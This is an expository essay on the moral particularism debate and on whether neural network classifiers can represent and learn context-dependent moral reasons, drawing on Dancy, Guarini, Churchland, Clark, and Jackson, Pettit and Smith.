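# Neural network classifiers and context-dependent moral reasons

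## Moral reasons, context and the question of learning

Moral particularism is the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on moral principles. Moral generalism is the view that moral truth, moral judgment or both require them. The dispute is more about the structure of morality than its content. Utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, while Kantians think one must act only on maxims that everyone could follow. They disagree about a great deal, but both are generalists because each thinks a general principle captures what makes actions right. Particularists answer that what matters in a situation, and whether it counts for or against an action, varies too much with the circumstances for principles to play any fundamental part.

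The best-known particularist is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whose books *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) shaped much of the debate. Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles, which meant that people could try out part of the dispute on a computer. What such a trial could show depends on several distinctions philosophers had drawn for their own purposes.

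### Contributions and verdicts

Suppose Jack attacks Jill, and she kills him because nothing else will save her life. Most people would call her action permissible, but the killing could still count against it. On one natural description, the killing does count against the action, but the defence of her own life counts for it and weighs more. A feature's contribution is what it adds for or against an action, and the direction of that contribution is the side on which it counts. All the contributions together determine the verdict, which is whether the action is permissible or impermissible.

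In a 2013 article about a network he had trained on moral cases, the philosopher Marcello Guarini distinguished two readings of "killing is wrong". As a total standard, it is an exceptionless rule. If Jill killed Jack, she did wrong, whatever the other facts, including self-defence. As a contributory standard, it means only that killing always counts against an action. On the strong conception of contributory standards, killing also counts by the same amount in every case, so a verdict can be reached by adding up the reasons. On the weak conception, which Guarini prefers, the direction stays the same but the amount may vary from case to case. Kirchin (2003), in *Particularism, Generalism and the Counting Argument*, likewise allows generalists to hold that telling the truth counts strongly in favour of one action and only slightly in favour of another.

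Particularism in Dancy's sense rejects contributory standards as well as total ones. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, gave up only total standards, so he was not a particularist in this sense. He saw no use in looking for exceptionless rules about what to do all things considered, but he listed types of conduct, such as acts of gratitude, that always carry some obligation.

### Does a reason keep its direction?

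Kirchin reports an example from Dancy in which a woman borrows a book from a friend, which gives her a reason to return it to him. She then learns that he stole it from a library. She should not give it back to him now, which raises the question of what has happened to her original reason.

Suppose you borrow a book from a friend and then learn that the friend stole it from a library. Atomism about reasons is the claim that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason on the same side in every case. An atomist can say that the loan still counts in favour of returning the book to the friend, but that the library's claim outweighs it. Holism about reasons is the claim that such a feature may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another case. A holist can say that the theft cancels the reason to return the book to the friend, so the library's claim has nothing to outweigh.

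Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Let a score be positive when she should hand the book to the friend and negative when she should not. Let L be 1 if he lent it to her and 0 if he did not, and let S be 1 if he stole it and 0 if he did not. An atomist might write the score as 2L − 3S, where the loan always adds 2 and the theft always subtracts 3. A holist might write 2L(1 − S) − S, where the loan adds 2 only if there was no theft, and the theft itself subtracts 1. For an honest loan, both formulas give 2. For a stolen book that he lent her, both give −1. If he stole the book but never lent it to her (perhaps she found it on a bus), the atomist's formula gives −3 and the holist's gives −1. With neither loan nor theft, both give 0. The formulas therefore agree on every verdict but differ in how the loan and the theft produce it. Multiplied out, the holist's formula contains the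 term −2LS, which no sum of one term for the loan and one for the theft can reproduce. A part of the output that cannot be split in this way is called an interaction.

Since the verdicts are the same, a holist has to find support elsewhere, for instance in what remains after a reason is outweighed. Väyrynen (2018) notes in *Reasons and Moral Principles* that such a reason can stay in force and leave a duty of compensation or a ground for regret. Someone who misses an appointment to pull a child out of a river owes the other person at least an explanation. It is less clear that the borrower owes the thief one, which somewhat supports the holist. Other examples also favour holism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a bluffing game in which the fact that a move involves lying may even count in its favour, because lying makes the game more fun. Dancy's most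 pointed example is wiping a torturer's brow, which is considerate, though he thinks that doesn't make it any better.

Atomists can reply that lying still counts against the bluff but is outweighed by the players' harmless pleasure. They can also say that the holist has described the reason incompletely, because the borrower's reason was always that the book was lent by someone entitled to lend it. Or they can look for a constant reason at another level, as Roger Crisp does when he appeals to justice to explain why the borrower should act differently in the two cases. Returning the book is just in one case and unjust in the other, and he holds that justice always counts in favour of an action. The second reply has a problem, because if the reason is a large bundle of facts, the same reason will seldom turn up twice, and it becomes harder to say that people act on it. Still, Väyrynen seems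 right that examples alone cannot settle the matter, because each side can redescribe the other's cases.

Holism is also a claim about what is possible. It could be true even if a feature counted in the same direction in every case that ever occurs, provided that nothing about being a reason guarantees this. The dispute is about basic reasons, whose force does not depend on some further reason or goal. Everyone agrees that some other reasons vary. For example, the fact that a road leads north is a reason to take it only for a traveller who wants to go north.

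### A vocabulary for context

For holists, a circumstance can matter without itself being a reason. They call it an enabler if it allows a feature to count as a reason, and a disabler if it stops the feature from counting as one. For example, a promise gives a reason to act only if the promised act is permissible, so permissibility is an enabler. A promise to help with a burglary therefore gives no reason to help. Duress is a disabler, because a promise made at gunpoint gives no reason to keep it. In the holist's account of the borrowed book, the theft is a disabler because it stops the loan from counting as a reason.

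Other conditions change how much a feature contributes, but not the direction of its contribution. An amplifier increases the amount. For example, planning a murder in advance makes the killing count more heavily toward impermissibility. An attenuator reduces the amount. In Guarini's example, the army of a country that is defending itself plans in advance how to keep its killing within the laws of war. This planning may reduce what the killing contributes to impermissibility, because it prevents the killing from getting out of hand. The same feature can thus be an amplifier in one setting and an attenuator in another. These changes are compatible with a weak contributory standard, because it doesn't fix the amount a feature contributes.

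If anything could be a reason in the right context, the colour of a shoelace would seem to have the same standing as the infliction of pain. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, describe this as a danger of flattening the normative landscape. Dancy's answer is the default reason, a feature that counts in a certain direction unless something in the context changes that. Pain is the usual example, because a further explanation is needed only when it is not bad. Shoelace colour, by contrast, counts only when something in the context makes it count.

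A contributory standard differs from a default reason in that a person could write down the conditions under which it holds. Guarini calls a claim or a list of conditions surveyable if a person could use it as a premise in practical reasoning, which limits its length and complexity. "Keep your promises unless you made them under duress or deception" is surveyable, but the same rule with forty thousand exceptions would not be. For Guarini, a contributory standard needs a surveyable list of enablers and disablers, because without one nobody could say when the feature counts in the stated direction. The list of amplifiers and attenuators need not be surveyable for this purpose. Dancy's default reasons have no surveyable statement of when the default holds.

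### Why holism is not yet particularism

Particularists have usually argued from holism. They reason that if the loan is a reason in one case and not in the next, no general statement about loans will be true, and the same will hold for promises, lies and killings. Every principle has exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. For example, killing is wrong except in self-defence, but killing in self-defence is also wrong if the defender used far more force than the attack called for.

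Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, and separately Pekka Väyrynen, replied that the conclusion does not follow, because a principle can include its own exceptions. Väyrynen's example is that a promise is necessarily a reason to do what one promised, unless one gave it under deception or duress. This principle is fully general, and it is also holist, because it makes having promised a reason in some cases and no reason in others. For the book, a principle would be that a loan is a reason to return the thing to the lender unless the lender stole it. McKeever and Ridge find this structure in Kant. On their reading, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness, and the way of getting it, are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

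Dancy and Margaret Little, another particularist, grant the logical point but make a weaker claim instead. If reasons are holistic, they say, it would be a "cosmic accident" if principles could capture how reasons behave. McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. Suppose that being good just is being a pleasure without malice. Then pleasure varies in its moral import, but a principle states exactly how, and this is no accident. In a review of *Ethics without Principles*, Chappell (2005) directed the charge of accident at particularists, arguing that if every killing of an innocent person has something against it, they must either call that a fluke or admit a rule.

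The generalists have the better of the logical argument, but they have shown only that holism leaves room for principles, not that there are any. Holism is compatible with a given feature having a short list of enablers and disablers, a long but finite list, or an endless one. An endless list would be easy to get, because nearly everyone accepts that two actions cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. A catalogue pairing every complete description of a situation with its verdict would therefore have no exceptions. Neither side counts such a catalogue as a set of principles, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

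A moral principle might explain why actions are wrong without anyone using it to decide, or it might help people decide without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with investment advice. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market consists in, but it is nearly useless to an investor deciding what to do, for whom "hold a diversified portfolio" is better advice. Dancy's official formulation of particularism concerns the possibility of moral thought and judgment. Chappell objected that people can obviously think morally without principles, and that the interesting issue is whether they can do it well. Väyrynen puts the generalist's claim in similar terms: people without principles are unlikely to get their judgments reliably right. Learning matters here because a reliable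 judge must cope with cases that nobody has shown her before.

### What a neural classifier does

A neural classifier is a program trained on examples to sort cases into classes. Each case goes in as a row of numbers, called inputs. In the simplest arrangement, every feature has its own input, which is 1 if the case has that feature (a killing, say, or a motive of self-defence) and 0 if it does not. Connections lead from the inputs to a layer of hidden units, and from there to an output unit. Each connection multiplies the value it carries by a weight, which can be positive or negative. A hidden unit adds up the values it receives and passes on a number that typically levels off when the total is very high or very low. The output might be close to 1 for "permissible" and close to −1 for "impermissible".

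Without hidden units, the output would depend on a weighted sum, like the atomist's formula for the book, in which each weight is a fixed contribution. With hidden units, a feature's effect on the output can depend on which other features are present, because an input that hardly changes a unit already near its maximum can make a large difference to a unit in the middle of its range.

The weights start out as small random numbers. The program works through a set of training cases that people have labelled, compares the network's output with each label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this, often thousands of times. This procedure and the formula for each unit are both rules, but as Guarini remarks, neither is a moral rule. The experimenter then tests the network on cases that were not in the training set, because a lookup table,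 which stores a verdict for each training case and cannot judge any other, would also score perfectly on the training cases.

Whether a network can represent contributions that depend on context is a mathematical question. Answering it means finding out whether any setting of the weights would make a loan count when the lender owned the book but not when he stole it, and how many hidden units that would take.

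Even if some setting of a network's weights would capture context-dependent contributions, training on a limited sample may never find it. Twenty features that are each present or absent already give 1,048,576 possible cases, and any learner, human or artificial, sees only a small fraction of them. If no feature tended to count one way, it is not obvious what a learner could infer from those cases about the rest.

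A network that succeeded at both would have learned at most how the people who supplied the labels judge, and those people may be mistaken. Its success would bear more directly on whether a judge needs principles than on whether principles explain why actions are right or wrong. Even on the first question, the evidence would need interpreting, because a network that was never given a principle may still have acquired general tendencies, spread over its weights. Someone would have to find out whether those tendencies can be stated in a form a person could grasp, and a list of correct verdicts is not enough to determine that, as the two formulas for the stolen book showed.

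## 1969 to 1998: What networks can represent, and Churchland's account of moral knowledge

### A network that can only add

The simplest network that can learn from examples is the single-layer perceptron, which has no hidden units. It outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, is above zero and "no" otherwise. Each feature adds the same amount whatever else is true of the case, so the perceptron is atomistic by construction and meets even Guarini's strong conception of contributory standards.

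Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out many limits of such networks in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The best-known limit concerns the rule "exactly one of two features", which logicians call exclusive or. Suppose a patient needs one dose of a drug, and a second dose would harm her. Two nurses, Ana and Noor, are looking after her. Let A be 1 if Ana gives a dose and 0 if she doesn't, and let N be the same for Noor. The patient gets the right treatment if exactly one of them gives a dose. A perceptron for this task computes aA + nN + c, where a and n are the weights and c is the constant, and it has to satisfy four inequalities:

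- Neither nurse gives a dose: c ≤ 0
- Only Ana does: a + c > 0
- Only Noor does: n + c > 0
- Both do: a + n + c ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives a + n + 2c > 0. Adding the top and bottom lines gives a + n + 2c ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no weights satisfy all four lines, and more training would not help.

The four cases can also be drawn as the corners of a square. A perceptron separates "yes" from "no" with one straight line, and mathematicians call a set of verdicts linearly separable if such a line exists. For the two nurses, the "yes" cases sit at opposite corners, and no straight line can separate them from the other two. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four corners, and 14 of them are linearly separable. With three features, 104 out of 256 are, and with four, only 1,882 out of 65,536, which is less than 3 per cent. These counts overstate the problem for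 atomism, though, because nobody thinks moral verdicts are assigned to cases at random.

An atomist can also redescribe the example, saying that what counts in favour of the treatment is that the patient received the amount she needed, not that Noor gave a dose. With that fact as a single input, a perceptron can classify all four cases using one weight. The proof therefore rules out fixed contributions only for a given way of coding the cases, and an atomist can propose a different one.

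### What a hidden layer adds

With a hidden layer, the network can do this recoding itself. One hidden unit can switch on when A + N − 0.5 is above zero, which happens if the patient receives at least one dose. Another can switch on when A + N − 1.5 is above zero, which happens only if she receives two. The output unit subtracts the second unit's signal from the first's, subtracts a further 0.5, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. The result is 0.5 with one dose and −0.5 with none or two. Each unit still only adds and applies a cut-off, but the output unit adds the hidden units' signals instead of the original features.

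Finding such weights by training is harder than writing them down, because the label on a case gives the correct output but not what the hidden units should have done. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to estimate how much each earlier weight contributed to it. In *Connectionism and the Mind*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) use exclusive or as an example of a problem that an older learning rule cannot solve without hidden units, and then solve it with backpropagation. They date the revival of network models in cognitive science to the early 1980s.

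The same kind of hidden unit can represent the holist's examples, such as the borrowed book. Let B be 1 if the woman borrowed the book from her friend, let T be 1 if he had stolen it, and let the score for returning it to him be 2B − 3BT. If he owned the book, borrowing it adds 2 to the score. If he stole it, borrowing it adds 2 − 3 = −1, so it counts against returning the book. In the holist's earlier formula, that −1 came from the theft itself. If the last term is −2BT instead, borrowing a stolen book adds nothing, so the theft disables the reason. If it is −BT, borrowing still adds 1, so the theft only attenuates the reason. A network needs one hidden unit that switches on for B and another that switches on only for B and T together. The weight from the second unit to the output determines whether the theft attenuates, disables or reverses the reason.

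George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved versions of the universal approximation theorem, published in 1989. According to the theorem, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer approximates the function to within that margin over the whole range.

For features that are either present or absent, the result is easy to see without the theorem. The network can have one hidden unit for each possible case. For the case in which features 1 and 3 are present and feature 2 is absent, the unit adds the first and third inputs, subtracts the second, and switches on if the total is above 1.5. Only that case reaches 2, so no other case turns the unit on. The weight from the unit to the output can then be set to that case's score. This works for any assignment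 of scores, including one in which every feature changes direction from case to case without any pattern.

It also shows what the theorem leaves out. With twenty features, the network would need 1,048,576 hidden units, one for each possible case. Many functions need far fewer, but the theorem only guarantees that some finite number is enough. Whoever set the output weights would need to know the right score for every case beforehand, and the theorem puts no limit on how many cases a learner must see. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the weights. Backpropagation changes them in small steps and can stop where every small step would increase the error, even when much better weights exist elsewhere.

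This gives particularists some support, because it answers the objection that a machine built out of sums cannot represent reasons that depend on context. But a learner must also find the right weights, and some rules are much harder to learn than to represent. One example is parity, which extends the nurses' rule to any number of features and depends on whether an odd number of them are present.

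### What verdicts leave open

The atomist's and the holist's formulas for the borrowed book agreed on every verdict, so a network can judge every case correctly without having the right contributions. An example about killing shows how widely the contributions can vary. K is 1 if someone kills, S is 1 if she acts in self-defence, and a score of zero or more means the action is permissible.

| Formula | Neither | Killing only | Self-defence only | Killing in self-defence | What killing adds in self-defence |
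| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3K + 4S | 0 | −3 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| −3K + S + 2.5KS | 0 | −3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −3K + S + 3KS | 0 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −3K + S + 4KS | 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All four formulas forbid killing without self-defence and permit everything else. The formula −3K + 4S has no interaction term, so killing always subtracts 3, as the strong conception requires. In −3K + S + 2.5KS, killing always counts against the action, but self-defence reduces the amount from 3 to 0.5, which is compatible with a weak contributory standard. If the interaction term is instead 3KS, self-defence disables killing as a reason. If it is 4KS, killing in self-defence counts in favour of the action. Raising the interaction coefficient from 2.5 to 3 or 4 thus changes a generalist's view of killing into a holist's without changing any verdict.

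Comparisons between cases would narrow this down. Most people think it better to defend oneself without killing than to kill in self-defence. The formulas with 3KS and 4KS do not fit this judgment, because they score the killing as no worse or even better. But −3K + 4S and −3K + S + 2.5KS rank all four cases in the same order, so even a complete ranking would not show whether there is an interaction. That would require knowing how much better one case is than another, and people's moral judgments may not be that precise.

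Even exact scores would not be enough to distinguish a reason from the conditions that enable or disable it. The formula 2B − 3BT can be read as the theft reversing the force of the loan. It can also be read as the loan always favouring returning the book by 2, while the theft counts against it by 3 and the loan enables it to do so. The arithmetic is the same because BT treats the two features alike. This does not help atomists, since some contribution depends on context on either reading.

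If verdicts are not linearly separable, as with the nurses, the features as coded must interact, but separable verdicts don't show whether the features interact. Inspecting a network's weights would show which formula that network computes, but another network with the same verdicts might compute a different one, and so might the people who labelled the cases.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes/no features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. An additive formula for twenty features contains 21 numbers, including the constant. Allowing every pair to interact raises this to 211, and allowing every triple raises it to 1,351. If every combination of features may interact, the formula contains 1,048,576 numbers, one for each possible case, and is equivalent to a list of the verdicts on all of them. A thousand labelled cases would be plenty for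 estimating the additive formula and might be enough for the pairs, but would be too few for the triples unless most of those interactions were zero or followed some pattern.

### Churchland's moral state space

Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, spent much of the 1990s arguing that moral knowledge consists of trained connections between neurons. He had already given a similar account of scientific knowledge, and by 1998 he had extended the moral version to learning, perception, argument and character. On this account, a morally competent person is skilled at recognising what is going on among the people around her and at acting suitably in response.

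The account depends on the idea of a state space, in which each point is a pattern of activity across a layer of units. Churchland's model was a network trained on photographs to distinguish faces from other things, male faces from female ones, and a few named people from one another. Training had divided its state space into one region for faces and another for everything else, and had divided the face region by sex, with a small area for each named person. He proposed that the brain has a similar space for morality, in which the region for morally significant actions is divided into bad and praiseworthy ones, and lying, cheating, stealing and murder each have their own area. Each area has a prototype at its centre, which is the pattern that a typical example would produce. On this account, seeing an action as a lie means having a pattern of activity close enough to the prototype for lying.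 Similar vices lie close together, so a person can judge an unfamiliar action by the prototypes nearest to it.

Churchland labelled his drawing of this moral space conjectural. He was extrapolating from an existing network for faces to a hypothetical one for morality.

Whether prototypes can separate the cases depends on which space the prototypes are in. One common way to form a prototype is to average the examples. With the two nurses, the "yes" cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the "no" cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so averages of the raw features can't distinguish them. In the hidden layer described earlier, both "yes" cases land on the point (1, 0), because the "at least one" unit is on and the "two" unit is off. The "no" cases land on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are both closer to their own average than to the "yes" point. Comparing a new case with prototypes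 can handle interactions, but only because the hidden units have already rearranged the cases. On Churchland's account, most of a person's moral education would consist of learning that rearrangement.

The account explains several familiar features of moral life. Moral learning is slow because it requires many small adjustments to the connections, and a child who sees a narrow or distorted sample of conduct will form distorted prototypes. A situation is morally ambiguous if it activates two prototypes that call for incompatible actions. For instance, someone who has heard a trivial but hurtful remark about a friend may see repeating it as either honesty or needless cruelty. Moral argument works more by moving people from one prototype to another than by deducing conclusions from premises. In Churchland's example, people who disagree about abortion stress how much the early fetus resembles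 a person or a mere cluster of cells. These explanations are attractive but loose enough to fit almost any pattern of moral judgment, and Churchland derived no measurable prediction from them that a theory of moral rules would get wrong.

### Churchland's case against rules

Churchland argued more directly against rules in a later essay, *Rules* (2015). He points out that chimpanzees, wolves and lions share food, defend one another and punish offenders, though they have no language in which to state a rule. He also describes a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost the ability to use or understand language after a stroke but could still comfort crying children and divide pastries fairly between them. Another example is an American congressman who went on television to defend a public display of the Ten Commandments but could name only three when the host asked him to list them. Churchland thinks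 the man may well have a good character anyway, and if so, it does not come from consulting a list.

His other argument concerns speed. A basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules could not find and apply the relevant one in time to pass the ball. Churchland thinks the brain avoids this search because its connections all work at once. He illustrates this with a small imaginary network that recognises five emotions in faces, in which 4,096 input units each connect to 80 hidden units, making 327,680 connections. If the brain's 100 trillion connections supported prototypes at the same rate, it could hold about 1.5 billion of them. He treats this as a theoretical upper limit, but it is very rough, since nothing suggests that the ratio in a toy network holds for a brain.

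These arguments work quite well against the view that people make moral decisions by reciting rules to themselves, but few generalists hold that view. A person can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar, so the congressman's poor memory is weak evidence about what guides him. Aunt Betty's case is only a family anecdote, and because she learned right from wrong while she still had language, it bears on using moral knowledge, not on acquiring it. If a principle is supposed to explain why actions are wrong, it doesn't matter whether anyone could apply it during a basketball game.

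Churchland's account also supports holism less than it might seem to. In another of his examples, a pupil notices Johnny trying to take a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael and at once sees a theft. But Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier, in which case Johnny is only taking it back. This wider context changes the judgment by showing that the action was not a theft. An atomist can accept this and still hold that theft always counts against an action. To support holism, Churchland would need an example in which the pupil correctly classifies the action as theft and the theft counts for nothing, or counts in the action's favour.

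Churchland also says that the concepts people use to interpret new situations are always general. In his 1998 account he allows that someone might come to see many scattered moral prototypes as instances of one larger prototype, much as Kant and Hobbes tried to bring many duties under a single idea. So although he rejects the view that moral knowledge is stored as sentences, he does not reject general moral knowledge, and his account is compatible with a network in which killing counts in the same direction in every case.

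### Clark's objection and Churchland's reply

Andy Clark, a philosopher who shares Churchland's view of the brain, thought Churchland had undervalued language. His objection and Churchland's reply appeared in *Moral Epistemology Naturalized* (2000), edited by Campbell and Hunter. Churchland had called moral rules a "pale and partial reflection" of what a person knows. Clark agreed that people know more than their maxims express, but he compared maxims to a farmer's rake and plough, which are tools that let her work land she could not otherwise have worked, rather than pale reflections of her ability to farm.

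Part of his argument is that moral reasoning is something people do together. When they debate euthanasia or the regulation of the internet, they have to find a policy that groups with different needs can accept. They do this by stating what each group wants, often very briefly, and then exchanging proposals and objections. However finely tuned the connections in a person's brain are, she cannot take part in this until she puts some of what she knows into words.

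Clark also argued that individual learners need words. Learning procedures with no built-in knowledge of a subject, he wrote, tend to find only fairly superficial regularities in their examples. Recoding the examples can make deeper regularities easier to find. In poker, 9-10-jack-queen-king and 10-jack-queen-king-ace contain different cards, but anyone who labels both hands "straight" can see at once what they share. Clark thinks that words such as "promise", "right" and "duty" do the same for conduct. By learning these words, a child receives groupings that earlier generations found slowly, by trial and error.

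Clark's evidence came from a study of chimpanzees by Roger Thompson and colleagues. The researchers taught some chimpanzees to associate one plastic token with pairs of matching objects, such as two cups, and a different token with pairs that did not match. Those chimpanzees could then judge whether two pairs stood in the same relation. They treated two cups and two shoes as alike, because both pairs match, and they treated a cup and a shoe as like a ball and a banana, because neither pair matches. Chimpanzees without the token training could not learn the task. The task has the same structure as the problem of the two nurses, because the relations differ when exactly one of the pairs matches. Clark conjectures that a trained animal recalls a token for each pair and then only has to compare the tokens. The task is far removed from moral reasoning about promises, but the experiment gives some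 support to the claim that labels can help a learner grasp a pattern it otherwise could not.

It gives less support to moral principles. Having the word "promise" helps a child to notice promises, but she does not learn from the word that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. The philosopher Bruce Hunter raised a related worry with Clark, that labels might help people learn and discuss morality without any rule guiding what they do. Clark replied that people also evaluate their own plans, asking whether an action would be greedy or how they would feel if someone else did it, and that this makes it hard to separate judging from guiding. That seems right, but a particularist can ask whether an action is greedy and still hold that greed counts differently in different cases.

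Churchland accepted most of the objection. In his contribution to Campbell and Hunter's volume, he agreed that an account confined to brain mechanisms would miss something vital. He said that language preserves moral experience beyond a single lifetime, lets people discuss it together, and makes it possible to penalise offences consistently. He even thought that most moral progress had taken place in laws and institutions, and that the average modern North American is probably little better as a person than someone in the ancient Near East. But he insisted that rules are useless to anyone who cannot already recognise the things they mention. Following a rule against cruelty requires the ability to see cruelty, which he maintained comes from trained connections. He also argued that language cannot have created moral reasoning, because other social mammals manage complicated relationships without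 it.

In a short rejoinder, *Making Moral Space* (2000), Clark attributed his remaining disagreement with Churchland to the role of moral talk and the conception of morality itself. He accepted that wolves and chimpanzees navigate a social world, but held that discussing shared ideas such as rights and equality is part of what makes a practice moral. The disagreement was therefore partly about what to call moral. It also involved the factual question of whether a learner could acquire human moral distinctions from examples alone, without the words people use to draw them.

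The success of a network trained on descriptions of moral cases would not answer that question. If the network's inputs include "killing", "lying" and "self-defence", the people who prepared them have already done the recoding that Clark attributes to language. The network can then learn how these features combine without having to discover that they are the features worth combining.

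## 1999 to 2009: Could someone without principles learn right from wrong?

Clark and Churchland disagreed about how much words help people learn right from wrong, but both assumed that a person can learn from a limited number of cases and then judge new ones. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith thought this ability was enough to refute particularism. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they argued that nobody could learn a moral word from examples unless the actions it applies to had a pattern in common. Dancy had already tried to answer a similar charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), where he suggested that neural networks might help explain how such learning is possible.

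### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith begin with someone who hears that an action involved breaking a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides the action was right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and she returns to her first verdict. Each time, she changes her mind because of a descriptive fact, meaning one she could understand without having decided whether anything was right or wrong.

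The rest of their case concerns how she came to judge in this way. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs it in enough detail to set it out in steps:

1. A person learns the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. She can then apply it correctly to actions she has never come across.
3. She could not do this unless right actions had something in common that she had picked up from the examples.
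4. What they have in common must be descriptive, because moral words apply to actions because of what the actions are like in other respects.
5. If right actions have a descriptive pattern in common, then a true general statement connects descriptive features with rightness. Generalists say there is such a statement, and particularists deny it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third may seem too strong, since many words, such as Wittgenstein's example "game", apply to things with no single feature in common. Suppose there were only four games. The first and second have a winner, the second and third use a ball, and the third and fourth involve taking turns, but no feature belongs to all four. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that the games still have something in common, because each of them has a winner, uses a ball or involves taking turns. They call this a disjunctive commonality.

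Someone who knows the three features can look for them in a fifth activity, whereas someone who has memorised a list of four games has nothing to apply to it. The features are therefore more useful than the trivial similarity that any four things share, which is that each is one of the four. They would still need refining, since an election has a winner and is not a game. A pattern that fitted the word "game" exactly would probably be very complicated, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith accept that it might be.

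Jay Garfield objected that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, and nobody has produced a short, clear account even of what games have in common. Tsu agrees and adds that if the pattern is too complex to put into words, its defenders must explain how anyone learns it. A trained network provides at least the outline of an explanation, because training adjusts its weights to fit a complicated pattern in the examples without anyone having to state the pattern first. So networks, which Dancy used to defend particularism, also help his opponents.

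Jackson, Pettit and Smith support the fourth step by pointing out that people expect moral differences to have descriptive explanations. For example, people ask someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide what the relevant difference is. The three argue that if right actions had nothing descriptive in common, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" so consistently to those actions and no others.

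Tsu answers that people also use the word "jade" consistently, though it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions. The example is weaker than it looks, because jade has two patterns to learn rather than none. Someone who had handled only jadeite could not work out from its chemistry that nephrite counts as jade too. She would have to come across both minerals, or go by their appearance, which is a descriptive pattern of another kind.

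### Dancy's reply

Dancy accepted that people acquire moral concepts from experience of instances, but he denied that the instances have to be similar in a way that only a generalist could accept. He could draw on the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. On her account, people learn what is typical of birds and don't need a feature that every bird has.

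Jackson, Pettit and Smith also had an answer to this, which was that if an action is wrong whenever it has enough of the features of typical wrong actions, then having enough of them is itself the pattern. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, objects that two actions could both fit the pattern even though one was a much more typical wrong action, and that the pattern would not explain the difference.

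A small example suggests that someone could. Suppose there are five typical features and an action is wrong if it has at least three of them, so that 16 of the 32 possible combinations count as wrong. An action with all five features is more typical than an action with three. But each feature always counts toward wrongness, so a perceptron could apply the rule. Learning from typical cases is therefore compatible with atomism. The example would support Dancy only if the same feature made an action more like the typical wrong actions in one setting and less like them in another.

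Networks with hidden units allow for context-dependent reasons, and nobody has to give them a moral rule. If people learn in a similar way, they could learn right from wrong from examples, without learning principles. Dancy made the suggestion again in *Ethics Without Principles*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his earlier book described a virtuous person's skill as a "contentless ability" to discern what matters. A network gives some idea of what such an ability might consist of.

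Dancy was describing a possibility and had not trained a network on moral cases. One coherent explanation is enough to answer the charge that particularists cannot explain moral learning at all. But it does not show that people actually learn this way, or that a network trained on a realistic number of moral cases would judge new ones well.

Another particularist reply draws on John Horty's work on default reasoning. In his starting example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. She is competent with the word "bird" partly because she knows when to give up the assumption that birds fly. That assumption resembles Dancy's default reasons. However, people also learn when a default fails from a finite number of examples, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith can repeat their question about the exceptions.

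John McDowell's work suggests a more radical reply, that perhaps only someone who shares certain interests and concerns can see what unites right actions. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. Many Chinese people see this as an act of filial piety, but an outsider could watch it several times without seeing why. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare reasons to tin openers, which are physical objects that physics cannot group together. Anyone who knows what a tin opener is for can recognise a new one, however strange its shape.

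This shows that a learner may need more than a list of descriptive features, but her verdicts could still depend on those features. The woman in the promise example may need to care about promises and lives before the facts affect her, but once she does, her verdict changes when the facts change. If her verdicts are reliable, some function connects the facts with them. McDowell could accept this, as long as no one could find the function without sharing her concerns. The disagreement is then about the fifth step, and about whether such a function would be a moral principle.

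### Are a network's weights a moral principle?

The weights of a trained network define a function that gives a single output for each combination of inputs, and anyone with the weights could write that function out as a long equation. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could therefore argue that a network that judged moral cases well would have learned the pattern that particularists say does not exist.

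Whether the weights amount to a moral principle depends on what a principle is supposed to do. In the weakest sense, there only has to be a function from descriptive features to verdicts. One could also require that someone can state the function, that a person can use it in reasoning, or that it explains why actions are right or wrong. These requirements come apart:

| Function | Can someone state it? | Can a person reason with it? | Does it explain why actions are right or wrong? |
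| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A catalogue of every possible case and its verdict | No, it is too long | No | No |
| The weights of a trained network | Yes, as a list of numbers | No | Not by themselves |
| "A promise is a reason to act unless one gave it under deception or duress" | Yes | Yes | In part, if it is true |
| "The right action is the one that produces the most happiness" | Yes | Seldom | Yes, if it is true |

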